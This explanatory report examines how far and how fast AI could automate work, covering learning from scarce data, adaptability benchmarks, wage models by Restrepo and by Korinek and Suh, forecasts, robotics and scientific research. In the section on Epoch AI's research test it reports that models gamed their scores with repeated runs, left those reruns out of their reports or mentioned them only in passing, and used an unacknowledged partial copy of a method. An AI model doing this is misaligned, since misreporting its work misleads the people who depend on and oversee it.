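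So if companies keep building data centres, scarce data alone won't protect human work for centuries, but it could still delay automation considerably, especially for tasks that few people do.

### When data on old tasks are enough

Data on one task can also help with another. In the model, the data a machine can use for a task are the sum of the data on all tasks, weighted by their usefulness for that task. If every task receives useful data from every other, directly or through a chain of similar tasks, automation becomes complete in the long run whatever the value of σ.

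It is still disputed how much of what real AI systems learn on one task transfers to others. A single language model can answer questions about both computer security and business ethics, which suggests a lot of transfer. But in a 2024 study, training a model on one classification task helped with tasks of the same kind and had mixed effects on other kinds.

Uneven transfer could slow automation outside the technology sector. Suppose data on coding help a lot with other software tasks but little with nursing or construction. The economists show that stronger transfer within software can then delay automation everywhere else, because it makes computing power more valuable in software. But their formula gives this delay only when σ is above 1. If tasks are complements (σ below 1), better software machines make machine time cheaper relative to wages, and other sectors automate sooner.

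The economists give only a verbal argument about new tasks. A new task starts with no data of its own. If data on old tasks don't help much, people do the new task first and produce the data that machines need. If data on old tasks are useful enough, machines can do the new task almost as soon as it appears.

A made-up example connects this argument to the lag. Suppose pharmacies start offering genetic tests that show which medicines suit a patient. Suppose also that AI needs the equivalent of 10,000 recorded consultations before it can explain the results more cheaply than a pharmacist, and that pharmacists record 1,000 a year.

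| Consultations' worth of data from older tasks | Years until AI takes over (T) | Share of tasks people would do if all new tasks were like this, at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 26% |
| 8,000 | 2 | 6% |
| 9,500 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

If pharmacists instead recorded 100,000 consultations a year, even the lag in the first row would fall from ten years to about five weeks. AI could therefore take over a popular new service quickly, while people continued to provide a rare one.

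The economists add that when new tasks arrive quickly, the tasks most similar to them are also new and have little data, which would make T longer. The table of lags above treats T and the arrival rate of new tasks as independent, so it may understate how much work people keep in a fast-changing economy.

Although AI needs more examples than a person to learn a task, it may need less practice than a whole workforce, because every copy of an AI model can use what one copy has learned, while each person has to learn separately. Suppose a pharmacist needs 100 consultations to learn the new service and AI needs 10,000. Once more than 100 pharmacists have to learn it, they need more consultations in total than AI does.

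### Would AI that does today's jobs also learn tomorrow's?

Mazeika and colleagues, who created the Remote Labor Index, argue that AI may break the historical pattern. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did calculations for a living, but those people could learn jobs that calculators couldn't do, because they had general mental abilities that calculators lack. AI developers are trying to build systems with such abilities. A system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have many of them, so it could also automate new jobs as they appeared.

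The argument depends on the system doing today's work "without overfitting". Developers might instead reach a perfect score by training AI separately on each kind of job, which would produce something more like a very large collection of calculators. The index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private to guard against memorised answers, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar floor plans and advertisements. It is therefore impossible to tell from a high score alone which kind of system produced it.

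A perfect score also wouldn't directly show whether a system could do work that the index leaves out, such as tutoring or managing a team. Even a very general system may need to learn a firm's customers, software and unwritten rules. New employees have to learn these too, so the need to learn them would protect workers from being replaced only if people learned them faster than AI.

Mazeika and colleagues are still right to challenge the assumption that people always get new tasks first. If AI became as good as people at learning in general, a task's newness would no longer give people an advantage. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes the goal as AI that masters all cognitive work, "including new tasks that don't even exist yet", so mastering every task on a present-day list wouldn't be enough.

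### Measuring how efficiently AI learns

The most direct way to measure T would be to put an AI into an unfamiliar job and record the time and cost required before it was worth employing. Existing tests measure only parts of this.

Many of them build on an idea from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every person and still be unable to learn draughts. He proposed measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency" instead, which is how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks relative to its experience and built-in knowledge.

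Chollet's benchmark, ARC (now called ARC-AGI), tests this with puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The change might be to fill every enclosed shape with red. It differs from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers should not help much.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much computation. These scores are old, but they show why any measure of adaptability should include cost, since a model that can learn a new task only at enormous expense may not replace anyone.

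A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions. Players must work out the goal and rules by trying things, and their score depends partly on how many actions they take. Learning a game this way is more like starting a job than solving a grid puzzle is. But a game responds to each action at once, while a new pharmacist may never hear whether a patient followed their advice. Players also don't need to remember the rules a month later or notice when they change.

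### Learning from practice

AI models have recently become much better at improving with practice. Epoch AI tests this by having models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games.

An experiment from August 2026 was less favourable to AI. Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games, and tested four kinds of AI agents designed to learn from their own experience. The study measured how players chose their moves rather than how often they won. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, a Japanese summary of the study, reports that 29 of the 32 students improved on the measure for their game, mostly by looking further ahead instead of taking the largest immediate gain. The agents'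 improvements were short-lived and patchy. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents reflected on their mistakes but couldn't turn those reflections into lasting changes in their play.

The two results may differ because of the models, the games or what the researchers measured. Epoch's test includes some of the newest models, so it is probably the better guide to what AI can do now. Ten plays of one board game are still far from a year in a job, where an employee has to retain what they have learned while learning different things.

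*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a longer test, in which Google DeepMind gave four agents a single goal in the video game, to defeat the Ender Dragon at the end. The agents wrote and corrected their own programs for controlling the players and shared what they learned through a common memory. They reached the dragon's world after about 13.5 hours, then needed another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal it. They killed the dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes into the test.

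The agents therefore kept working towards one goal for more than a day and overcame many failures without help. But people have written so much about Minecraft online that the agents probably already knew a lot about it, so the run doesn't show how they would handle an unknown game. They also died 605 times, or more than five times per agent per hour. Dying does little harm in Minecraft, but a pharmacy couldn't let AI learn a new service through hundreds of serious mistakes.

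AI can also learn by changing the model while it works, a method called test-time training. In January 2026, researchers used one such system, TTT-Discover, to speed up a small program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the result beat the best human version by more than 15%. The experts who had set the problem called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

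This is learning at a very high level, but a computer can check the task's results, and AI already does best at that kind of work.

### Can AI discover a method it hasn't seen?

Research is a hard test of adaptability because its purpose is to discover things that aren't in any training data. AI research is especially important, since better training methods could shorten the time AI needs to learn every other task.

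*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the paper introducing the method. Each had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access, but each could use 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, equivalent to running one processor for about four months.

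GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Fable 5's produced none. Sol's figure would have been 35% on a more generous count, but Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, and Sol's method slowed training down. Even Sol's small gain seemed to come from methods it already had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. An employer would have to check everything these models reported, which would use up much of the time they saved.

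Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial copy that it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when it was given the paper. So a lack of original ideas explains only part of the models' difficulty, since they also struggled to carry out an idea already shown to work.

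The test may understate AI's ability relative to people's. Epoch chose a method that had succeeded, but most attempts to improve on a strong method fail, so a typical researcher with the same computing budget might also have achieved little. The test also covers only one discovery, and inventing a training method is far harder than learning most new jobs. A model that failed at it could still learn within a week to explain a new genetic test.

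In a July 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended problems. The agents received the central question of one of two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer it. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, criticizes most tests of AI research for using narrow tasks where a computer can easily verify success. TTT-Discover's task was of this kind. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but the study suggests that AI now learns the technical side of unfamiliar research much faster than it learns to judge which results are worth having.

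## What full automation would do, and when forecasters expect it

If AI could learn every task, including each new one as soon as it appeared, people could still keep working without becoming poorer, because computing power would be scarce and firms would have to decide where to use it. In the task model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), people continue to earn wages, on average higher than if AI had never existed, but their share of national income falls towards zero.

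### Restrepo's two assumptions

The first assumption is that developers create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. This definition concerns only technical feasibility, since a task may need so much compute that no firm would use AI for it. It includes physical work, with computers controlling machines, and work that relies on social interaction. An AI therapist may lack the human touch, but Restrepo assumes enough compute could make up for this, for example by making the therapist tireless and available at any hour.

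The second assumption is that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^15 operations per second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 in 2023, and that 10^54 might be possible in the long run.

### Why AI ends up doing all bottleneck work

Restrepo divides work into two kinds:

- Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy and feeding people.
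- Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both its amount and its value stay bounded. Hospitality and literature may be examples.

A bottleneck in this sense need not stop growth. If σ is at least 1, output can keep growing while the amount of one task stays fixed. That task still counts as a bottleneck because the value of one more unit of it rises without limit. Work is supplementary only if the value of an extra unit stays below some ceiling, however rich the economy becomes.

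The argument that AI takes over all bottleneck work has four steps:

1. AI can do everything and compute keeps growing, so output can grow without limit.
2. Suppose that only people do some bottleneck task. There are only so many people, so the amount of this task is limited.
3. By definition, either output stops growing, which contradicts step 1, or the value of one more unit of the task rises without limit.
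4. The compute needed for that unit has a limited cost. Eventually the unit is worth more than the compute, and firms start using AI for it.

The third step fails for supplementary work. The value of an extra unit of this work may never reach the cost of the compute, so people may keep doing it themselves.

This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which is often taken to mean that AI should specialise in some goods and people in others. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the paper, Restrepo answers with an example in which AI makes bread and people make wine. The amount of bread would keep growing while the amount of wine stayed the same, until extra wine was worth more than extra bread. AI would then make both, though people could still make wine.

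### A small example

Suppose an economy has 100 people and produces only pharmacy visits. Each visit requires one prescription check and one conversation with the patient, and each task takes a person one hour. AI needs 1 unit of compute for a check and 4 for a conversation.

| What AI can do | Units of compute | Visits per hour | Hourly wage, in visits | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
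| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Checks only | 600 | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Both tasks | 600 | 200 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Both tasks | 7,600 | 1,600 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Both tasks | 79,600 | 16,000 | 0.8 | 0.5% |

Once AI can do both tasks, a complete visit takes 5 units of compute, so each unit adds 0.2 visits. A pharmacist who talks to a patient saves the 4 units AI would have used, enough for 0.8 visits elsewhere. The pharmacist's wage is therefore worth 0.8 visits. No pharmacy would pay more, because AI would be cheaper, and if the wage were lower, pharmacies would compete to hire people instead of using AI.

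The 100 people together are worth 400 units of compute, so output is 0.2 × (compute + 400). If all work is a bottleneck, the general formula is

Y = A · (Q + C₁H₁ + C₂H₂ + …)

- Y is output and Q is total compute.
- A is the output that one more unit of compute adds.
- H₁ is the number of people with skill 1.
- C₁ is the compute needed to replace one of them at the task where replacing them takes the most compute.

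The wage of a person with skill 1 is A × C₁. Before AGI, extra compute is useful only if there are enough people to do the tasks it can't do. In the example, 600 units of compute are no more useful than 100 when AI can only check prescriptions. After AGI, the contributions of compute and people add together, so every extra unit of compute raises output by the same amount. Extra compute doesn't raise wages, so the labour share shrinks towards zero as compute grows.

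More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower wages either. If AI needed half as much compute for both tasks, a pharmacist would save only 2 units per conversation, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be 0.8. The wage would fall only if AI improved more at conversations than at checks.

Wages for supplementary work don't keep growing. Suppose some people can only play music, an extra concert is worth 0.6 visits to listeners, and AI would need 5 units of compute to replace the musician. That compute could produce one visit, so nobody would use it for a concert. The musician keeps the job and earns the equivalent of 0.6 visits. If demand pushed the pay above one visit, AI would take over.

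In the real economy, the labour share might take a long time to fall this far. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. If replacing a person took that much, replacing 8 billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times the compute that existed in 2023. If compute doubled every year, it would reach that level in 16 to 23 years, and people could still receive up to half of all income at that point. This is a very rough guide, because AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain.

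### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone where everyone produced things the old way, they would earn the old wage. If that were higher than the new average wage, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the new average wage can't be lower than the old one. In the example, it is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

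This compares full automation with no compute. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that workers may not gain when today's partial automation becomes full automation. The pharmacy example supports this point. When AI learns to hold conversations as well as check prescriptions, output doubles from 100 to 200 visits, but the wage falls from 1.0 to 0.8 because people are no longer the only ones who can talk to patients.

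In Restrepo's account of the transition, some workers lose pay. If compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as the software exists, workers' pay drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that only they could do. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate more gradually and total wages rise throughout, although some groups' wages fall for a while.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute and labour would be the only scarce resources. Suppose every pharmacy visit needs a consulting room and there are only 100 rooms. Without AI, half of them are empty and the wage is 0.5. With AGI and 600 units of compute, AI could fill all 100 rooms by itself. An extra worker would then add nothing, so the wage would fall to zero and the owners of the rooms would receive all the income. Real economies are more flexible, but the example shows that the wage guarantee can fail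 completely. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but replies that wages and income from other scarce resources would still rise in total, which doesn't help a worker who owns no land. He adds that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Another objection is that the model assumes doubling all work doubles its value to consumers, whereas richer people shift their spending towards services such as health care and education. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI could become politically powerful enough to prevent workers from being paid what they contribute.

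On the other hand, they think unlimited growth may require less than Restrepo's AGI. If every task AI can't do is supplementary, the economy can keep growing without automating those tasks.

### Why wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier result with a similar model. They divide work into very small tasks, ranked by how much compute a machine needs for each. New jobs only recombine these tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for instance, involves deciding what you want, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before AI existed. If the human brain's finite capacity limits how complex these tasks can be, machines will eventually be able to do all of them.

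Wages then depend on a race between automation and investment in machines. Automation spreads the machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer. People earn more than machines only as long as

capital / labour > share of tasks automated / share not automated

Here one unit of capital does as much work as one person. With ten units of capital per worker, people lose their advantage once 91% of tasks are automated. Only people can do the other 9%, but those tasks are too few to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines on the automated ones. If σ is 0.2, the wage peaks at about seven times its level without machines, when about 82% of tasks are automated, and then falls by about 85%.

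Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, taking the 5- and 20-year periods from a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
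| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, then a long tail | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat.

The two papers reach different conclusions about wages mainly because they start from different economies. Restrepo starts with no compute, while Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61% of tasks. By their numbers, the wage starts at about 1.40 and falls to 0.50 under full automation, a loss of almost two thirds. But the wage in their model would also be 0.50 without any machines, which is consistent with Restrepo's proof that full automation leaves total wages no lower than they would be without AI. The wage falls back to that level because Korinek and Suh assume that machines are equally good at every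 task. If AI needed one unit of compute for each task in the pharmacy example, the wage would rise from 0.5 to 1.0 and then fall back to 0.5.

Korinek and Suh's comparison is more relevant to people working today, because these workers' wages already reflect decades of automation. But wages may not collapse. If some tasks always remain for people, wages in the model keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. That threshold is about ten times the historical rate of 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimated, but about half the rate needed to leave people with 1% of tasks by 2030.

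The 18% limit depends on being able to build ever more machines without running short of anything. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

### How fast would output grow?

In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows as fast as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, but still at a steady rate. For example, if research effort has to grow by 3% to raise productivity by 1%, as Jones and Tonetti assume, output grows a third faster than compute.

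Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so economic growth in his model doesn't explode as it does in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation of full automation. If firms used their higher output to buy more compute, growth in output and growth in compute would speed each other up.

Thompson and colleagues think compute might instead grow too slowly. They report that improvements in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed only a factor of 45. If both kinds of progress slowed, more compute would cost proportionally more, and firms might keep employing people for decades to do tasks AI could do.

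The microprocessor figures are too old to be of much use for judging today's AI chips. But the argument still matters, because most forecasts of full automation leave out the cost of running AI everywhere.

### When do forecasters expect it?

| Forecaster | Date | What AI could do by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | Likely in 2027 | Replace all human researchers at an AI company |
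| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Automate all white-collar work |
| Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* | By 2030 | Match the best human experts in every field |
| John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | In 3 to 4 years | Beat top experts at all mental work done on a computer |
| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | Median of 2040 | "Full automation" |

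Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their 2027 date is for when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Both of their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Schulman gave his estimate in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?").

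Erdil's forecast is the only one that may cover full automation in the demanding sense, which includes physical work and cost. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) gives the 2040 median when introducing a November debate but doesn't define the term there.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and all the group's forecasters moved their dates for AI that can replace researchers to 2027.

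In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know why their model was wrong. The surprise is a reason to expect AI to replace researchers sooner, but also a reason to distrust the model's precise dates. The new forecasts also depend heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

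Surveys of AI researchers give later dates, but they are not good evidence about the date now, because they came before the rapid progress of 2026. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) contains a poll from more than a decade ago, in which the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the 69-year gap must come largely from how respondents understood the questions.

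### Automating AI research is not automating the economy

Automating all AI research would directly add little to task breadth, because that research is a very small part of the economy's work. An AI company could replace all its researchers while every pharmacy still employed pharmacists. AI research also suits AI unusually well, because researchers do it on computers and can often measure whether a change improved a model.

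Some forecasters think automated researchers would quickly make AI better at everything else. In the November debate, Kokotajlo argued that AI's current limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear relatively quickly, and that AI could then learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

Erdil mainly doubts that AI research can speed up so much without more compute or new real-world data. In a "software-only singularity", better AI keeps finding ways to use the same resources more efficiently, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Evidence that AI now speeds up research doesn't settle the question, because the easiest improvements may run out.

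Even AI that could do all office work wouldn't immediately do it everywhere. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Beren Millidge, in the same conversation as Schulman, suggested that AI might do brilliantly on every benchmark and still fail to cross the gap between simulations and the real world. Firms would also have to set up and test the AI, and physical work would need robots, which factories have to build.

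Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a system like GPT-6 could not yet automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people use in their jobs.

Automated research could even temporarily delay automation elsewhere. Restrepo notes that if science or other very valuable uses take up most of the compute, less is left for ordinary work. An AI company might earn more by using its chips to search for better algorithms than to answer pharmacy patients' questions. Pharmacies would then keep their staff until compute became cheaper.

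## Work that may stay with people

A shortage of compute would only delay automation, but other limits could keep some work with people for much longer, perhaps for good. A limit is technical if no machine can do the task, and economic if a machine can do it but costs more than a person. A limit is a matter of choice if customers or lawmakers want a person to do the work even when a machine would be cheaper.

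### Why physical work is hard for machines

Moravec's paradox applies most strongly to physical work. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec noted that computers could match adults at draughts but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing, grasping and walking, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it difficult even when it takes little computation.

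A lack of data is another reason some manual work may stay with people. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone has recorded how firmly fingers hold a sleeve. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where a robot distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and can't pick it up if it uses too little.

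Developers can create the missing data, but slowly. For the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for robots in simulated homes, people steered a robot through each of 100 household activities 200 times. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), this produced about 1,950 hours of examples, or almost 20 hours per activity.

### A growth model with physical bottlenecks

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what happens to workers' income if physical tasks need far more compute than mental ones. In the model, the amount of work on each task is

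human work + compute / α

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work.

Restrepo's model lets α vary between tasks, although Bara says that Restrepo assumed the same α for every task. In the pharmacy example, a conversation took four times as much compute as a prescription check. Bara departs from the model by dropping its two main assumptions, one at a time.

In the first case, total compute stops growing at some maximum. If that isn't enough to replace everyone who does an essential physical task, people keep doing some of it. This limit is economic, because machines could do the task but compute is scarce.

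In the second case, compute grows without end, but α is infinite for at least one essential physical task, so no machine can ever do it. Bara then assumes that output is

Y = A · (mental work)^(1−β) · (physical work)^β

Workers' share of income settles at β. If β is 0.5, workers keep half of all income however much compute there is. The task also slows growth but doesn't stop it. If compute grows by 22% a year and nothing else changes, output grows by about 10%.

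This result holds only because the formula, like Zeira's, sets σ to exactly 1. If σ were below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume, workers' share would rise towards 100% and output would stop growing unless people got better at the physical task. If σ were above 1, their share would fall towards zero, even though no machine could do their work.

It is also hard to see why α would be infinite. Bara suggests limits on energy or reaction time, but a human body does all these tasks on roughly 100 watts. So physics doesn't rule out a machine that can do them, although it may be a long time before anyone knows how to build one.

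Bara's numerical example has enough compute for all mental work after 11.5 years and for all physical work after 92. These dates are unreliable because the example gives the whole world's AI compute to an economy with about 500,000 full-time workers. It also treats an estimate of 10^22 operations per second as if it were 10^22 per year, which makes compute about 30 million times too scarce. The table corrects these problems one after another.

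| Assumptions | Years until compute suffices for all mental work | Years until it suffices for all physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's example | 11.5 | 92 |
| Compute of 10^22 operations per second | 0 | 6 |
| Also 3.5 billion workers, roughly the world's workforce | 0 | 50 |
| Also compute growth of 54% a year instead of 22% | 0 | 23 |

The 54% is the average for 2007 to 2023 in the estimates that Restrepo cites. Bara's range for the compute that physical work needs is very wide, and its low end would cut the 23 years to about 10. The zeros mean that there is enough compute, whether or not anyone has the software. The model also leaves out the cost of the robot's body. It is useful for showing how physical tasks could preserve workers' income, but gives almost no information about how long they will.

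### What robots can do in 2026

Robots are reliable when their task stays the same, which is why robot vacuum cleaners work well. Robots that can do many different tasks are much less reliable.

In September the robotics company Figure published results from trials in 30 homes that were new to its humanoid robots. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A model without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9%, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Figure ran the trials itself, but its standard was fairly strict. Any trial in which someone had to step in for safety counted as a failure, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field.

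The jump from 9% to 56% suggests that more data can overcome much of the difficulty, as Bayesian Investor expects. But a household saves little time if it has to remake almost half the beds its robot makes, and a pharmacy couldn't use a robot this unreliable to give injections.

Some home robots also depend on people whom the customer doesn't see. 1X sells its NEO robot with remote supervision by a company expert for chores it can't yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites MIT Technology Review's assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. In those cases a person still does the work from another place.

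Success also varies greatly between tasks that look equally simple. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports these success rates for simulated tasks before and after a round of improvement:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Hang mugs | 11% | 26% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

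Real rooms add further variation. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera position, instruction wording and table height among the things that can change. It also criticises typical evaluations for using fewer than 15 trials. Even a robot that succeeded in all of 15 trials could have a failure rate of up to 18%, at the 95% confidence level.

Workplaces are easier for robots than homes because firms can arrange them to suit the machines. But in August, people were still faster than the humanoid robots in car factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, as Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)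 reports.

The number of robots also limits how much physical work can be automated. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth, so many of these robots may be attractions rather than replacements for workers. If companies ship about 50,000 this year and double shipments every year, they will have shipped a billion by about 2040. Non-humanoid robots will do some of the work, but even if general-purpose robots exist by 2030, most physical work will probably stay with people for years afterwards.

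### Driverless cars and their exceptions

Driverless cars show that people can still have work to do after a machine does a physical task well enough for wide use. By 2025 Waymo's cars were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in US cities with nobody at the wheel. People still clean and repair the cars, and remote workers respond when the driving software requests guidance in unclear situations.

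These exceptions need little labour on average. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's competitor Cruise, said workers were helping Cruise's cars remotely 2–4% of the time. If the cars needed help at evenly spaced times, one worker could support 25 to 50 of them.

But cars often need help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some asked a remote worker to confirm. Waymo later said that requests came in faster than its workers could answer them, and that waiting cars added to the congestion. A company therefore has to pay for enough people to handle the busiest hour, or accept that its service will sometimes fail.

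The remaining limit is partly technical, because the cars can't handle every situation, and partly economic, because reducing how often they need help may cost more than employing a few remote workers. This limit preserves some jobs but hardly restricts the number of rides a city can have. Even a worker who could support only 10 cars would make far more driving possible than a taxi driver does.

### Research that waits for experiments

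Scientific research combines mental and physical work, and the proportions differ widely between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, estimates how much this matters. (Benjamin Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones.) The study combines 207,049 research sessions from August and September, a survey of 528 scientists and an economic model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the model's results for a fixed research budget:

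| Field | Output with today's AI in wide use | Output if AI did every non-physical step |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Biology and materials science would also gain three to four times. In these laboratory sciences, physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time.

The formula for free tasks gives a similar result. If 60% of tasks become free, researchers move to the rest and σ is between 0.2 and 0.3, output rises to 3.1–3.7 times its original level. Much of that gain comes from moving researchers from data analysis to the laboratory. If they couldn't run experiments, output would rise by only 26–48%.

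Both columns of the table are scenarios, not measured gains or forecasts. The model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, so its estimated gains could be too high. It also leaves out the quality of hypotheses, which could make the estimates too low. An AI that chose better experiments might find a drug after 20 attempts instead of 200, even if each attempt took as long as before.

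In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models the gain from AI as depending on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Once AI does all the non-physical steps in biology, making it faster at them would add little.

Scientists' current use of AI is consistent with this. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but only about 12% of Claude sessions, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the Anthropic study. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks rated lowest for AI ability, which includes most physical tasks. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with 12 laboratory and field scientists, most of whom used AI only at their computers.

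In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Frequent AI users may be overrepresented, because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

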